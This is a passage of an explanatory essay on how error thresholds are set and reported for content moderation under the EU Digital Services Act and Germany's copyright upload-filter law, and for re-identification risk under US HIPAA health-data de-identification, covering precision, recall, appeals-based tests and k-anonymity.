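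The stronger half of the argument is that platforms and courts have to read the DSA in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Removing a lawful post interferes with freedom of expression, and leaving up illegal hate speech fails to protect people from discrimination. Precision reflects the first error and recall the second, while a single combined figure doesn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little. Wei and colleagues describe the threshold as "an implicit but intentional setting" and want both measures published because together they show its effects. Precision is still an imperfect guide to free expression because it doesn't show how many lawful posts a platform takes down.

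Plain accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 50 break the rules. Its filter removes 26 of them, misses 24 and wrongly removes one harmless post. The filter handles 999,975 posts correctly, so its accuracy is 0.999975, even though it misses almost half of the violations.

Wei and colleagues show the same effect with real comments. They ran a crude keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was harmless. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, compared with about 94% for removing nothing.

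Measuring recall takes much more labelling than measuring precision. People can estimate precision by rechecking a random sample of removed posts, but to estimate recall they have to search for violations among the posts that stayed up, where there may be very few. With ordinary random sampling, estimating a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would require people to label about 96,000 posts. At 24 misses per million, as in the example above, they would have to label about 4 million.

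Wei and colleagues treat this cost as a legal matter too, because the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. To reduce it, they propose stratified sampling. A second classifier sorts the remaining posts into bands by score, and people label a sample from each band, concentrating on the bands where violations and harmless posts are most mixed. A poor second classifier saves less work but doesn't bias the result, because people still supply the labels. In simulations, the best version cut labelling by up to half.

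### The first harmonised figures

The first reports to use the template came out in February 2026, and most very large platforms published a second round in August. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight social media platforms gave for the second half of 2025. The last column of the table is calculated from those figures.

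| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
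| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

If a platform measured all three on the same items, they reveal how many of those items broke the rules. Call accuracy A, precision P, recall R and the share of violating items b. Misses make up (1 − R) × b of all items. The classifier correctly flags R × b, so its wrongful removals make up R × b × (1 − P) / P. Together these errors must equal 1 − A, which gives

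b = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R).

TikTok's figures imply that about 96% of the posts in its test sample were violations. No social network consists almost entirely of violations, so TikTok probably tested its systems on posts it already had reason to suspect. Facebook's figures fit a sample in which violations were rare, as they are on a live platform. Precision depends on the share of violations in the sample, so TikTok's precision of 0.976 and Facebook's 0.96 can't be compared, although they appear in the same row of the same template.

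Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items. A precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 imply an accuracy of at least about 0.90, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have averaged over several classifiers or measured each figure on a different sample. Other platforms may have done the same, so the last column is only a rough guide. Platforms may correct their reports after publication, and Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original version on 1 April.

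The table gives YouTube's recall for user content as 0.0015. Taken literally, this means that its automated systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms. If most of these were automated and 86% were correct, a recall of 0.0015 would imply about 17 billion violating items in six months, which is hard to believe. Trujillo and colleagues say only that the gap between 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for ads raises questions about what the figures mean.

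Facebook's recall of 0.52 is more plausible. It suggests that the automated systems caught about half of the violations. People may have removed some of the others, so the figure may understate how much Facebook takes down overall.

Many platforms also failed to report by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only 7. (In another passage, Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures as being by country.) Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Pinterest's omission may be partly excusable, because the template excludes violations that lie solely in an image from the language figures. Country figures are a poor substitute because a Belgian total, for example, would combine Dutch, French and German, and could hide a classifier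 that works badly in one of them.

Outsiders have little to check these figures against. Platforms must send a "statement of reasons" to a public database for every restriction on a user's content, and the eight platforms filed about 630 million in the half-year. But the statements contain only metadata, so nobody can use them to find the post and judge whether the platform was right. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that the database and the reports now share the same categories, which makes it easier to look for mismatches. Trujillo and colleagues found many mismatches. LinkedIn reported 4 million own-initiative actions against content that broke its terms, but the database held about 150,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated.

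### Using appeals to test an error target

Users' appeals are another source of evidence. Davy reports that in late 2024, Meta's enforcement actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled, probably because Meta had begun to restrict more innocent posts. Davy warns against using appeals to estimate precision, however, because many people with a good case never appeal. He also criticises Meta for publishing no precision estimates of its own. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) has since introduced a figure for precision across the company's worldwide enforcement.

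In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta work out what appeals can prove even if most users never make one. Their argument is theoretical and uses no data from Meta or anyone else.

Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its automated removals will be wrong. It then automatically removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. By reversing a removal, the platform admits that it was wrong, so at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. Wrongful removals that nobody appealed could only raise the true figure, so this conclusion holds whether or not the people who appealed were typical.

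Some reversals may be mistakes. If a share ε of them are, there were still at least (1 − ε) × 47,000 wrongful removals. This exceeds the 30,000 that the target allows unless ε is above 36.2%, so the platform could defend its claim only by arguing that it should have rejected more than a third of the appeals it granted.

A platform can also know that it has breached its target before the appeals period ends. The DSA gives users six months to complain, but the platform breaches the target once it grants more than 30,000 valid appeals. If it will eventually grant 47,000, it reaches that limit after about 64% of them. If it will eventually grant 150,000, it does so after 20%.

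The test rests on several assumptions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the million removals, and each removal counts only once. A platform that counts the reversals it made in March will include some removals from January.
- The second reviewer sees the same evidence and applies the same policy just as strictly. If the platform restores posts on appeal whenever it is in doubt, a reversal no longer shows that the removal was wrong.
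- The reviewer is competent, apart from the share of mistakes that ε allows for.
- The platform fixed the target before it saw the results, and the target applies to these removals. A long-run average or an aspiration won't do.

Agarwal and colleagues think that faulty records would be the most likely cause of an alarm. For example, a platform's table of restored posts might mix successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after the platform withdrew a bad classifier. Such a mix-up would be worth finding anyway, because the platform couldn't say which removals its published precision covered.

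The same reasoning puts a ceiling on recall. Suppose users report 140,000 posts that the platform had left up, and the platform then removes them for breaking the rules. Even if all of its million automated removals were correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%, so it could not have met a target of 95%. The million must include any violating posts that the platform removed by other routes, or the calculated ceiling will be too low.

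Many platforms already have staff recheck a sample of removals, but comparing reversals with that internal audit, instead of with a target, only checks the audit and is no use for judging moderation. Agarwal and colleagues tried this comparison first and concluded that it doesn't work. Suppose the audit estimate is that about 2% of removals are wrong, with an upper limit of 2.5%, or 25,000 in a million. The alarm sounds if the platform reverses more than 25,000. If quality collapses and 10% of removals are wrong, the upper limit from a sound audit will rise above 100,000. Valid reversals can't exceed the 100,000 real errors, so the alarm won't sound. It sounds only if the audit has underestimated the errors or the records don't match.

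### How a platform could avoid failing

The platform controls nearly everything that goes into the test. It could grant fewer appeals, which would reduce reversals and stop the alarm without restoring any more lawful posts. It could also limit who may appeal. If only 2% of removals were open to appeal, reversals could never exceed a target of 3% of removals. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish the share of removals that users can appeal and to explain any fall in reversals.

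A subtler method is to define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, which the DSA seems to permit. In the example, the platform would report an accuracy of 95.3%. If it rejected half of the appeals it now grants, the figure would rise to 97.65%. The appeals could not be used to check this figure, because the platform would have calculated it from them.

Even an honest platform could pass the test while moderating badly. The test counts a decision as wrong only if it violates the platform's own policy, so removing lawful speech that the policy bans is not an error. If the classifier and the human reviewers misread the policy in the same way, few appeals will succeed. Groups that seldom appeal also get less protection, and the method can't detect discrimination between groups. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that a platform that passes should report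 "no contradiction detected" and never claim that the test proves its moderation is sound.

### Disclosure without a commitment

The DSA requires platforms to publish their past accuracy but not to set a target for it, so the results of appeals cannot be used to show that a platform missed one. Facebook's precision of 0.96 implies that 4% of the removals it measured were wrong, and the Act sets no limit on that share. If precision fell to 0.80 in the next report, Facebook would still meet its reporting duty by publishing that figure.

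Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish precision and recall targets in advance. Each target would cover a specific policy area, language, market, product and period, and the platform would later publish it next to the number of reversals and confirmed misses. A platform that wanted to lower a threshold in one region, as Meta did in October 2023, might then have to revise a public target first. They also set out the objections to making such targets compulsory:

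- A platform that faces consequences for missing a target will choose one that it can't miss. They suggest requiring it to publish the target that its own managers use, and to give reasons for any change.
- Separate targets for every policy, language and product would multiply the paperwork. Platforms could set them only where there are enough cases for a test to be informative, and disclose how much of their moderation the targets cover.
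- If the law also prescribed how to measure precision, it might lock in a bad method. They would leave the choice of method to platforms, as the template does now.
- Small languages and new products produce too few removals for reliable sampling, and reporting is already weakest there. User reports could still put a ceiling on recall.
- A platform could quietly redefine which posts a target covers. It would have to publish the definition along with the target.

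The objection about easy targets seems the most serious. Outsiders can't see which targets managers really use, so the suggested remedy depends on someone with access to the company's internal documents. The auditors the DSA already requires would be the obvious candidates. The proposal comes from employees of Meta, which would have to comply. It goes beyond what the law now requires of the company, but it would still let Meta decide what counts as an error and how many errors to allow.

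### Complaints, disputes and audits

Under Article 20, users can complain to the platform about a restriction on their content or account, and people who reported something can complain if the platform did nothing. Agarwal and colleagues cite a European Commission review of the Act's first two years, which reported that users contested about 165 million decisions and platforms overturned about 30% of them, nearly 50 million.

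The 30% figure doesn't measure the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong, because people are more likely to contest decisions that look mistaken. The total also combines many platforms, languages and policies, so it can't be used to judge any one company's performance. The template is only slightly more helpful. It sorts complaints by the type of decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account, but has no separate rows for automated decisions, languages or individual classifiers. Even if a platform declared an error target for its hate speech classifier, outsiders couldn't use the published complaint figures to check whether the classifier met it.

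Users can also take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body under Article 21. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Users choose which disputes to bring, so the rate doesn't show how often platforms err in general. It does suggest that platforms reject some valid complaints and that their own reversals therefore undercount their mistakes.

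These bodies handle few disputes compared with the 165 million complaints. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. About 3,300 were within its remit, and it issued about 1,500 decisions. According to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, the centre feared that YouTube was denying users meaningful access to the process. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. Platforms do not have to follow the rulings, but the template includes the percentage they implemented.

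Complaints and disputes each concern a single decision. If a platform removes posts that score above 0.80 and a user gets a post that scored 0.81 restored, the platform will still remove the next post that scores 0.81. Engineers may notice a run of reversals and raise the threshold, but a successful complaint doesn't oblige them to.

Audits cover the company as a whole. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, very large platforms must be audited at least once a year and must publish the report, with their response to the auditor's recommendations, within three months of receiving it. KPMG (2026) notes that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had still published no audit report by December 2025.

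Auditors check compliance with the Act one obligation at a time. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) contains an assurance report by outside accountants and a list by Google's management of the provisions it considered YouTube to have met. Under Article 15(1)(e), an auditor can ask whether YouTube published accuracy indicators and how it arrived at them. The article sets no maximum error rate, so an auditor cannot use it to tell YouTube that a threshold is too low. Auditors have more room to ask whether moderation works under the Act's separate duty to assess and reduce risks to society, but Davy finds that the risk and audit reports seldom contain the measures an outsider would need to judge this.

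Article 40 is probably the most direct way to find out a platform's thresholds. It lets regulators, and researchers approved by a national regulator, request internal data from very large platforms. Researchers can use it to study whether a platform's measures against risks are adequate, and Davy suggests that they ask for the precision and recall figures that companies already compute internally. They could also ask for a classifier's scores and a record of its thresholds, which would let them count how many lawful posts a change in threshold had affected. Davy expects it will be some time before anyone knows what such requests will yield.

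## Germany's copyright law, where parliament wrote the numbers

Germany's parliament wrote some of the cutoffs into copyright law, whereas the Digital Services Act leaves them to platforms. Since August 2021, a statute has set how much of someone else's film, song, text or photograph an upload can contain before a filter may block it without first consulting the user. These figures limit the length or size of the copied material; they are not classifier scores or error targets.

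### The two duties in Article 17

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive covers services such as YouTube, which store large amounts of material uploaded by users and promote it for profit. Such a platform is directly liable when a user uploads a protected work without permission. To escape liability, it must show that it made its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out the specific works that rightholders had told it about. It must also remove infringing copies quickly after a notice and try to stop them from being uploaded again.

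Paragraph 7 of the same article forbids the platform from blocking lawful uploads in the process. Users must be able to rely on the copyright exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. A filter can recognise ten seconds of a film, but whether they are a quotation depends on how they relate to the rest of the video.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to annul the filtering duties because they restricted freedom of expression. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that large platforms would in practice need automatic filters and that this restricts users' freedom of expression. It noted that none of the EU institutions or governments defending the directive could name an alternative. But it upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards, which it read strictly. A platform only has to make its best efforts to keep infringing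 works out, but it must actually leave lawful uploads up. A filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads is incompatible with freedom of expression. A platform also doesn't have to block material if it would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that the material was unlawful.

A duty of result, taken literally, allows no false positives, and no filter can guarantee that. "Adequately" is a less strict test, and the Court attached no error rate to it. The Court left the choice of measures to the platforms and told member states to strike a fair balance when they wrote the directive into national law. It expressly did not prejudge any of those laws.

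### When a platform must presume that an upload is lawful

Germany had already legislated by then. Reda and Selinger (2021), in *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17*, observed that the few states to act before it had copied Article 17 almost word for word, with no mechanism to prevent the blocking of lawful uploads. The German act, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021) or UrhDaG, introduced a category of "presumably permitted uses", which a platform must generally keep online even if a rightholder has asked it to block the work. Under section 9, an upload qualifies if it meets three conditions:

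1. It contains less than half of any other person's work. Images are exempt from this condition, so a user may include a whole photograph.
2. It combines the borrowed material with other content.
3. The borrowing is minor, or the user has flagged it as legally permitted.

Section 10 defines "minor" as up to 15 seconds of a film or video, 15 seconds of an audio track, 160 characters of a text, or 125 kilobytes of an image. The use must also be non-commercial or earn only insignificant income.

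The justice ministry's first draft, in 2020, was more generous. It would have made short non-commercial uses lawful outright through a new copyright exception, in return for payment to rightholders, according to *In copyright reform, Germany wants to avoid over-blocking, not rule out upload filters*. The final act creates only a rebuttable presumption that such uses are lawful. A 15-second clip may still infringe copyright, but it stays online until someone successfully challenges it. The government explained the lower limits in its bill to parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung des Urheberrechts an die Erfordernisse des digitalen Binnenmarktes* (2021).

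| Material | First draft | Act | Government's explanation of the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film or video | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | About 0.3% of a 90-minute film |
| Sound | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | About 7% of a song lasting three and a half minutes |
| Text | 1,000 characters | 160 characters | About 27 words, enough for a typical quotation |
| Image | 250 kilobytes | 125 kilobytes | At the lower end of typical file sizes for users' uploads |

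The government accepted that algorithms cannot recognise a quotation or parody from its context, so it chose criteria that a machine can check and that point towards lawful use. It inferred from the percentages that such short excerpts are lawful with "high probability" when the other conditions hold. But an excerpt's share of a song doesn't show how often people use excerpts of that length lawfully. To find that out, lawyers would have to judge a sample of real uploads.

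Elsewhere in the bill, the German government claimed only that presumably permitted uses are more likely than not to be lawful. If that were the whole test, the threshold would be 50%, which would make sense only if blocking a lawful parody were exactly as bad as publishing an infringing clip. The Court's reading of Article 17 gives more weight to the parody.

### From a match to a decision

A rightholder first asks the platform to block a work and supplies the information needed to find it, such as a digital fingerprint of a song. The platform compares new uploads with the fingerprints it has stored. When it finds a match, it has to sort the upload as follows.

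If the borrowing is minor and the upload meets the other two conditions, the platform publishes it and immediately tells the rightholder, who can complain. If the upload meets those two conditions but borrows more than the limits for minor use allow, the platform must tell the user about the blocking request, explain that the use needs a legal basis, and offer a way to flag it as permitted. The platform publishes the upload if the user flags it and can block it otherwise. If the upload consists only of the protected work, or contains half or more of it, the platform blocks it even if the user flags it, and the user can complain afterwards.

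If a blocking request arrives when the video is already online, for example because a licence has expired, the user has 48 hours to flag the video, and the platform must treat it as presumably permitted during that time. If the rightholder of a film or live broadcast asks, the presumption doesn't apply until the first showing has ended, so a platform can automatically block even a five-second clip of a football match during the match.

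Complaints go to the platform or to a recognised outside body. Both sides can comment, and an impartial human must decide within a week. A presumably permitted upload stays online until the decision is made, even if that takes longer. The platform is protected from liability for the upload only for that week, which gives it a reason to decide on time.

A "trusted" rightholder can have an upload blocked at once, using what the government called a "red button". A person working for the rightholder must first check the upload and declare that the presumption is wrong and that waiting would seriously damage the work's commercial value. The platform must then block the upload until it has decided the complaint. The government had in mind someone who combines parts of a current feature film with unrelated material and falsely flags the result as lawful. The platform decides which rightholders to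 trust, but rightholders can challenge that decision in court.

The act also requires platforms to temporarily exclude users who repeatedly flag uploads falsely and rightholders who repeatedly press the red button without good reason. Anyone who carelessly or deliberately claims another person's work, or a work in the public domain, owes damages to the platform and the affected user.

### A 12-second clip and a 20-second clip

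Suppose a student uploads a three-minute commentary on a 90-minute film and earns nothing from it. The film's distributor has asked the platform to block it, and its filter correctly identifies a clip from the film in the commentary.

| Clip in the commentary | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds of the film | Publishes the commentary and tells the distributor |
| 20 seconds, flagged by the student | Publishes the commentary and tells the distributor |
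| 20 seconds, not flagged | Blocks the commentary and tells the student how to complain |
| 12 seconds of a 20-second advertisement instead of the film | Blocks the commentary, because the clip is more than half of the advertisement |

The filter compares the clip's length with that of the original work, so it doesn't matter that 12 seconds is about 7% of the student's own video. For originals of 30 seconds or less, the 15-second limit has no effect because the half-work rule is stricter.

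Both clips may be lawful quotations if the student discusses the scene closely, or may infringe copyright if they are mere decoration, and the extra eight seconds do not change this. The 15-second limit determines only whether the student has to assert a legal right before publication. Asserting it carries some risk, because Section 12 protects users from copyright liability for minor uses until a complaint has ended, but not for longer uses that they flag.

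### The detector's own threshold

The legal cutoff of 15 seconds matters only after the filter has found a match. The filter does this by scoring how closely part of an upload resembles a fingerprint, and the act does not set the score that counts as a match. The act requires platforms to follow high industry standards, in proportion to their size, their audience, the kind of works their users upload and the cost of the technology. The German government expected many platforms to use automated filters but did not require them all to use the same technology.

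Suppose the platform treats a similarity score of 0.8 or more as a match. A user crops and mirrors a minute of the film, and the altered clip scores 0.7. The filter doesn't recognise the clip, so the platform publishes it without a flag, although it is four times the legal limit of 15 seconds. If the platform lowers its threshold to 0.6, it will catch the clip and ask the user to flag it. A filter can also miss clips because they are short. The government noted that very short uses often go undetected. On a platform whose filter recognised only clips of 20 seconds or more, the 15-second limit would have no effect.

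A lower threshold also produces more false matches, and the act's figures give little protection against those. If a pianist uploads her own recording of a Bach prelude and the filter mistakes it for a record company's version, the false match covers the whole upload. The presumption therefore doesn't apply, the platform blocks the recording, and she has to complain and wait. Reda and Selinger point out that the presumption does not cover mistakes about public-domain works or false ownership claims. In a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament's lower house, Specht-Riemenschneider objected that the bill no longer let users flag a work as licensed or out of copyright.

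Section 19 lets researchers obtain data on how platforms detect and block content, unless the platform has overriding interests. Researchers may have to pay the platform's costs. Rightholders can ask a platform how it blocks their works, but the section gives ordinary users no similar right.

### Arguments over fixed limits

Reda and Selinger criticised several parts of the act but credited it with a predictable minimum of protection for common uses such as parody, remix and quotation. A user can measure a clip before uploading it, whereas an Instagram user cannot find out how a hostile-speech classifier will score a comment. If the platform blocks a 12-second clip anyway, a court can see the mistake without studying the filter.

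People could also argue about the numbers before they became law. The public learned of Meta's 25% threshold from a newspaper, but the German limits appeared in successive drafts, with reasons, and outside experts commented on them. Article 17 had already drawn protests, which Reda told the Bundestag almost 200,000 people had joined. Publicity did not necessarily help users, though, since the text limit fell by 84% between the first draft and the act.

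Nothing changes legally between the fifteenth and sixteenth second of a clip, so the limit is arbitrary, as any fixed limit is. This does little harm here, because a user can still publish a 16-second clip by flagging it. The image limit is harder to defend. File size depends on compression as well as content, so a user can often get a photograph below 125 kilobytes by saving it at lower quality. At best, the limit favours copies too poor to replace the original.

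The limits also apply regardless of context. If someone pasted 15 seconds from the end of a thriller between holiday photographs, the platform would have to presume that the use was lawful. The government answered that people can correct such cases through complaints and the red button. This works reasonably well for infringing clips that stay up, but less well for lawful uploads that the platform blocks. Anyone who quotes a whole two-line poem has used more than half of it, so they cannot flag the quotation in advance. The government acknowledged that using more than half of a work can be lawful, but left those users to complain after the platform had blocked their uploads.

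That is probably the act's weakest point under EU law. In *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*, Brieske and Peukert conclude from the Court's judgment, its Advocate General's opinion and the European Commission's guidance that letting users complain after a block is not enough, and that filters should block only manifest infringements. Quoting a short poem in full is not, by that fact alone, a manifest infringement. Parliament could have let users flag such quotations too, though this would have led to more false flags.

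Other parts of the act fit the ruling better. According to Brieske and Peukert, the accepted signs of a manifest infringement include the length of the upload, the share of it that matches a protected work, and the degree of alteration. Germany's tests of length and proportion resemble the first two, although they measure how much the user took from the original. The Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb, a research institute for intellectual property law, thought that an earlier draft's special treatment of minor uses served the directive's requirement of proportionality and its bans on overblocking and general monitoring.

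The first draft drew the opposite objection, that Germany was adding an exception missing from the EU's list. *Article 17 of the Copyright Directive*, a commentary on that draft, argued that it was compatible with EU law. The change to a presumption weakens the objection, because a short use is now ultimately lawful only if it falls under an existing exception.

### What platforms published in 2021

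Brieske and Peukert collected 514 documents from the websites of eight platforms between July and November 2021, before and after the act came into force. They checked the platforms' published rules against six of its duties, including filters, flags, complaints and the red button. No platform fully complied with all six. None clearly offered users a way to flag lawful content before publication. YouTube told uploaders that they could assert the legality of a matched video, but the researchers could not tell whether the video would then be published immediately. Facebook mentioned such an option only after removal. During the study, the platforms mainly expanded their tools for detecting and blocking protected works.

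The researchers did not upload any test videos, and some procedures may have existed without public documentation. The six duties also did not include the treatment of minor uses, so the study cannot show whether platforms let 12-second clips through. Someone could test that fairly easily by uploading clips just under and just over 15 seconds and recording what each platform did.

Brieske and Peukert attribute the slow response partly to legal uncertainty while Poland's case was pending, and partly to unequal penalties. A platform that fails to block infringing works can owe rightholders damages. If it repeatedly blocks lawful uploads, the act lets a users' association seek an injunction but sets no specific penalty for breaching the rules on presumably permitted uses. Specht-Riemenschneider warned before the act passed that the risk of liability would still encourage platforms to block too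 much. A platform that worries more about damages than injunctions has a reason to set its detector's threshold low.

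## Health data and the meaning of a "very small" risk

US health privacy law contains both a rule with numbers in it, like the one in Germany's copyright act, and a vague standard that someone else must turn into a number. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds hospitals, health insurers and the firms that handle data for them. Once they have "de-identified" a patient's records, the rule no longer restricts what they do with those records. The number here is an estimated chance that someone could work out whose record it is, rather than a classifier score. If the estimate is too high, the hospital has to alter or withhold the data.

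### Two routes to de-identified data

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains both routes in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. It cuts dates down to the year and puts everyone over 89 into a single category. It may keep the first three digits of a patient's ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. In the 2000 census, 17 areas fell short, so hospitals had to replace their digits with 000. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

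The 20,000-person rule sets a minimum population for an area, not a level of risk. HHS cites an estimate that the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, or more than 100,000 people. With the full date of birth and five-digit ZIP code instead, the share rises above 50%.

The second route is Expert Determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no figure for "very small", explaining that the same file may be safe with one recipient and risky with another. The expert therefore has to define an acceptable risk for each release. Bernier and Knoppers (2021) object that such qualitative wording leaves the scope of privacy law ambiguous,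 and that hospitals and scientists may avoid sharing even anonymised data for fear of breaking the law.

A fixed list is easier to follow but can miss obvious risks. *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data*, a 2015 paper by El Emam and Malin for the US Institute of Medicine, includes an example table of 27 patients that lists only sex and year of birth. The table satisfies Safe Harbor, yet 11 of the patients have a combination of sex and birth year that nobody else in the table shares. For example, anyone who knows that Bob was in the trial and was born in 1965 can find his record. Safe Harbor also ignores traits such as race and most occupations. Even the 000 code can reveal a patient's location in New Hampshire, because the state has only one area small enough to need it.

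### From a group of 11 to a risk of 0.09

Experts often use a measure called k-anonymity. They choose the quasi-identifiers, which are traits that don't name anyone but that an outsider might know, such as age, sex and postal area. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 others.

Suppose an attacker knows that a woman is in the data but knows only these traits about her. If n records match, he has to guess, and his chance of picking hers is 1/n. Every group has at least k members, so his chance is at most 1/k. With k = 11, this maximum risk is 1/11, or about 0.09.

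Because 1/11 is about 0.0909, a program that applied a limit of 0.09 without rounding would reject groups of 11 and require at least 12.

The guarantee limits an attacker's chance of picking the right record, but he may not need to pick it. If all 11 people in a group have HIV, he learns the woman's diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. A stricter method, l-diversity, requires the sensitive values within each group to vary. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said in 2016 that this method might not be advisable for published trial reports because it limits what scientists can infer from them.

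### What happens to a group of four

Suppose a hospital wants to publish individual records for 80 patients, showing each patient's age group and whether the patient was readmitted. It assumes an attacker might know a patient's age but not whether that patient was readmitted.

| Age group | Patients | Readmitted | Chance of picking the right record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 40 | 4 (10%) | 0.025 |
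| 70–79 | 24 | 4 (17%) | 0.042 |
| 80–89 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 0.083 |
| 90 and over | 4 | 3 (75%) | 0.25 |

The group of four patients aged 90 and over exceeds a risk limit of 0.09. The hospital can merge it with the group above, making a group of 16 patients aged 80 and over with a risk of 0.0625. Researchers will then see a readmission rate of 37.5% for the merged group and won't know that the rate was 25% for patients in their eighties and 75% for the oldest. The hospital can instead delete the four records, but the overall readmission rate then falls from 17.5% to 14.5%, and the file no longer contains anyone over 89. Three readmissions among four patients is weak evidence, but it might have prompted someone to look at more hospitals.

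Deleting a small group from a published table of counts may not hide it. If the hospital publishes the total of 80 and the counts for the three larger groups, anyone can subtract to find the missing count of four. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) therefore requires researchers using data from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, to hide a second count as well. The policy would also bar a table showing the readmission figures above, because each is below 11.

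### Where 11 and 0.09 came from

The minimum of 11 began as a rule for such tables. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had it in place by January 2009. Researchers who sign its data use agreement may not show any count from 1 to 10, or percentages from which a reader could work one out. ResDAC says the rule is meant to protect patients' confidentiality, but doesn't explain why the minimum is 11.

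Other organisations chose other minimums. El Emam and Malin collected these precedents and converted each into a maximum risk.

| Smallest group allowed | Maximum risk | Where El Emam and Malin found it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | Some public health offices |
| 5 | 0.20 | The most common choice |
| 11 | 0.09 | US sources, including Medicare |
| 20 | 0.05 | Canadian sources |
| 25 | 0.04 | The largest they found |

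They concluded there was "no agreed-upon threshold", even for very sensitive data. The recommended minimum count was 3 for some HIV data and 5 for some abortion data, both lower than Medicare's minimum for routine counts. They attributed the differences partly to tolerance for risk, how sensitive the data is, and who receives it and on what terms.

In 2016 the EMA turned one of these precedents into a recommendation. It publishes clinical reports that drug companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine, and the companies have to anonymise them first. The EMA cited the Institute of Medicine's report and precedents for public releases of health data, and advised a "conservative" threshold of 0.09 (9%), though a company could justify a different one. Health Canada adopted the same figure, and EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), written for companies that submit to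 either agency, encourages its use.

Whether 0.09 is conservative is debatable. El Emam and Malin suggested groups of 20, or a risk of 0.05, for data released to the public with no restrictions or tracking. The EMA requires users to register and accept terms that forbid re-identification, which might justify a less strict figure. But in its guidance, the EMA also tells companies to assume that no mitigating controls exist when data are public.

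Researchers then adopted 0.09 because regulators used it. *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data* calls it the common threshold and cites the EMA and Health Canada. *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data* chose it to be consistent with both regulators and with large data holders. *Re-identification risk threshold literature review*, on the website of El Emam's research group (ehealthinformation.ca), answers a frequent question about the threshold by citing its many precedents, including a later international standard. Precedent makes a number predictable and easier to defend, but it does not show that patients would accept a risk of one in 11.

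A few specialists had a large part in this history. HHS credited Malin with synthesising the concepts in its 2012 guidance, and the EMA relied on a 2015 paper he wrote with El Emam. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* discloses El Emam's financial interest in a company that makes de-identification software. This is a reason for people outside the field to examine the figure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

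For years, few companies calculated the risk. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covered 29 early products, excluding generics and drugs for rare diseases. Companies rated the risk only in words such as "low" for 26 of them and calculated a figure for two. Parexel, which runs clinical trials for drug makers, found a calculated assessment in one of 11 procedures that the EMA published in 2021. Under the 2024 instructions, companies should preferably calculate the risk and must justify a verbal rating.

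### How the same data can pass or fail

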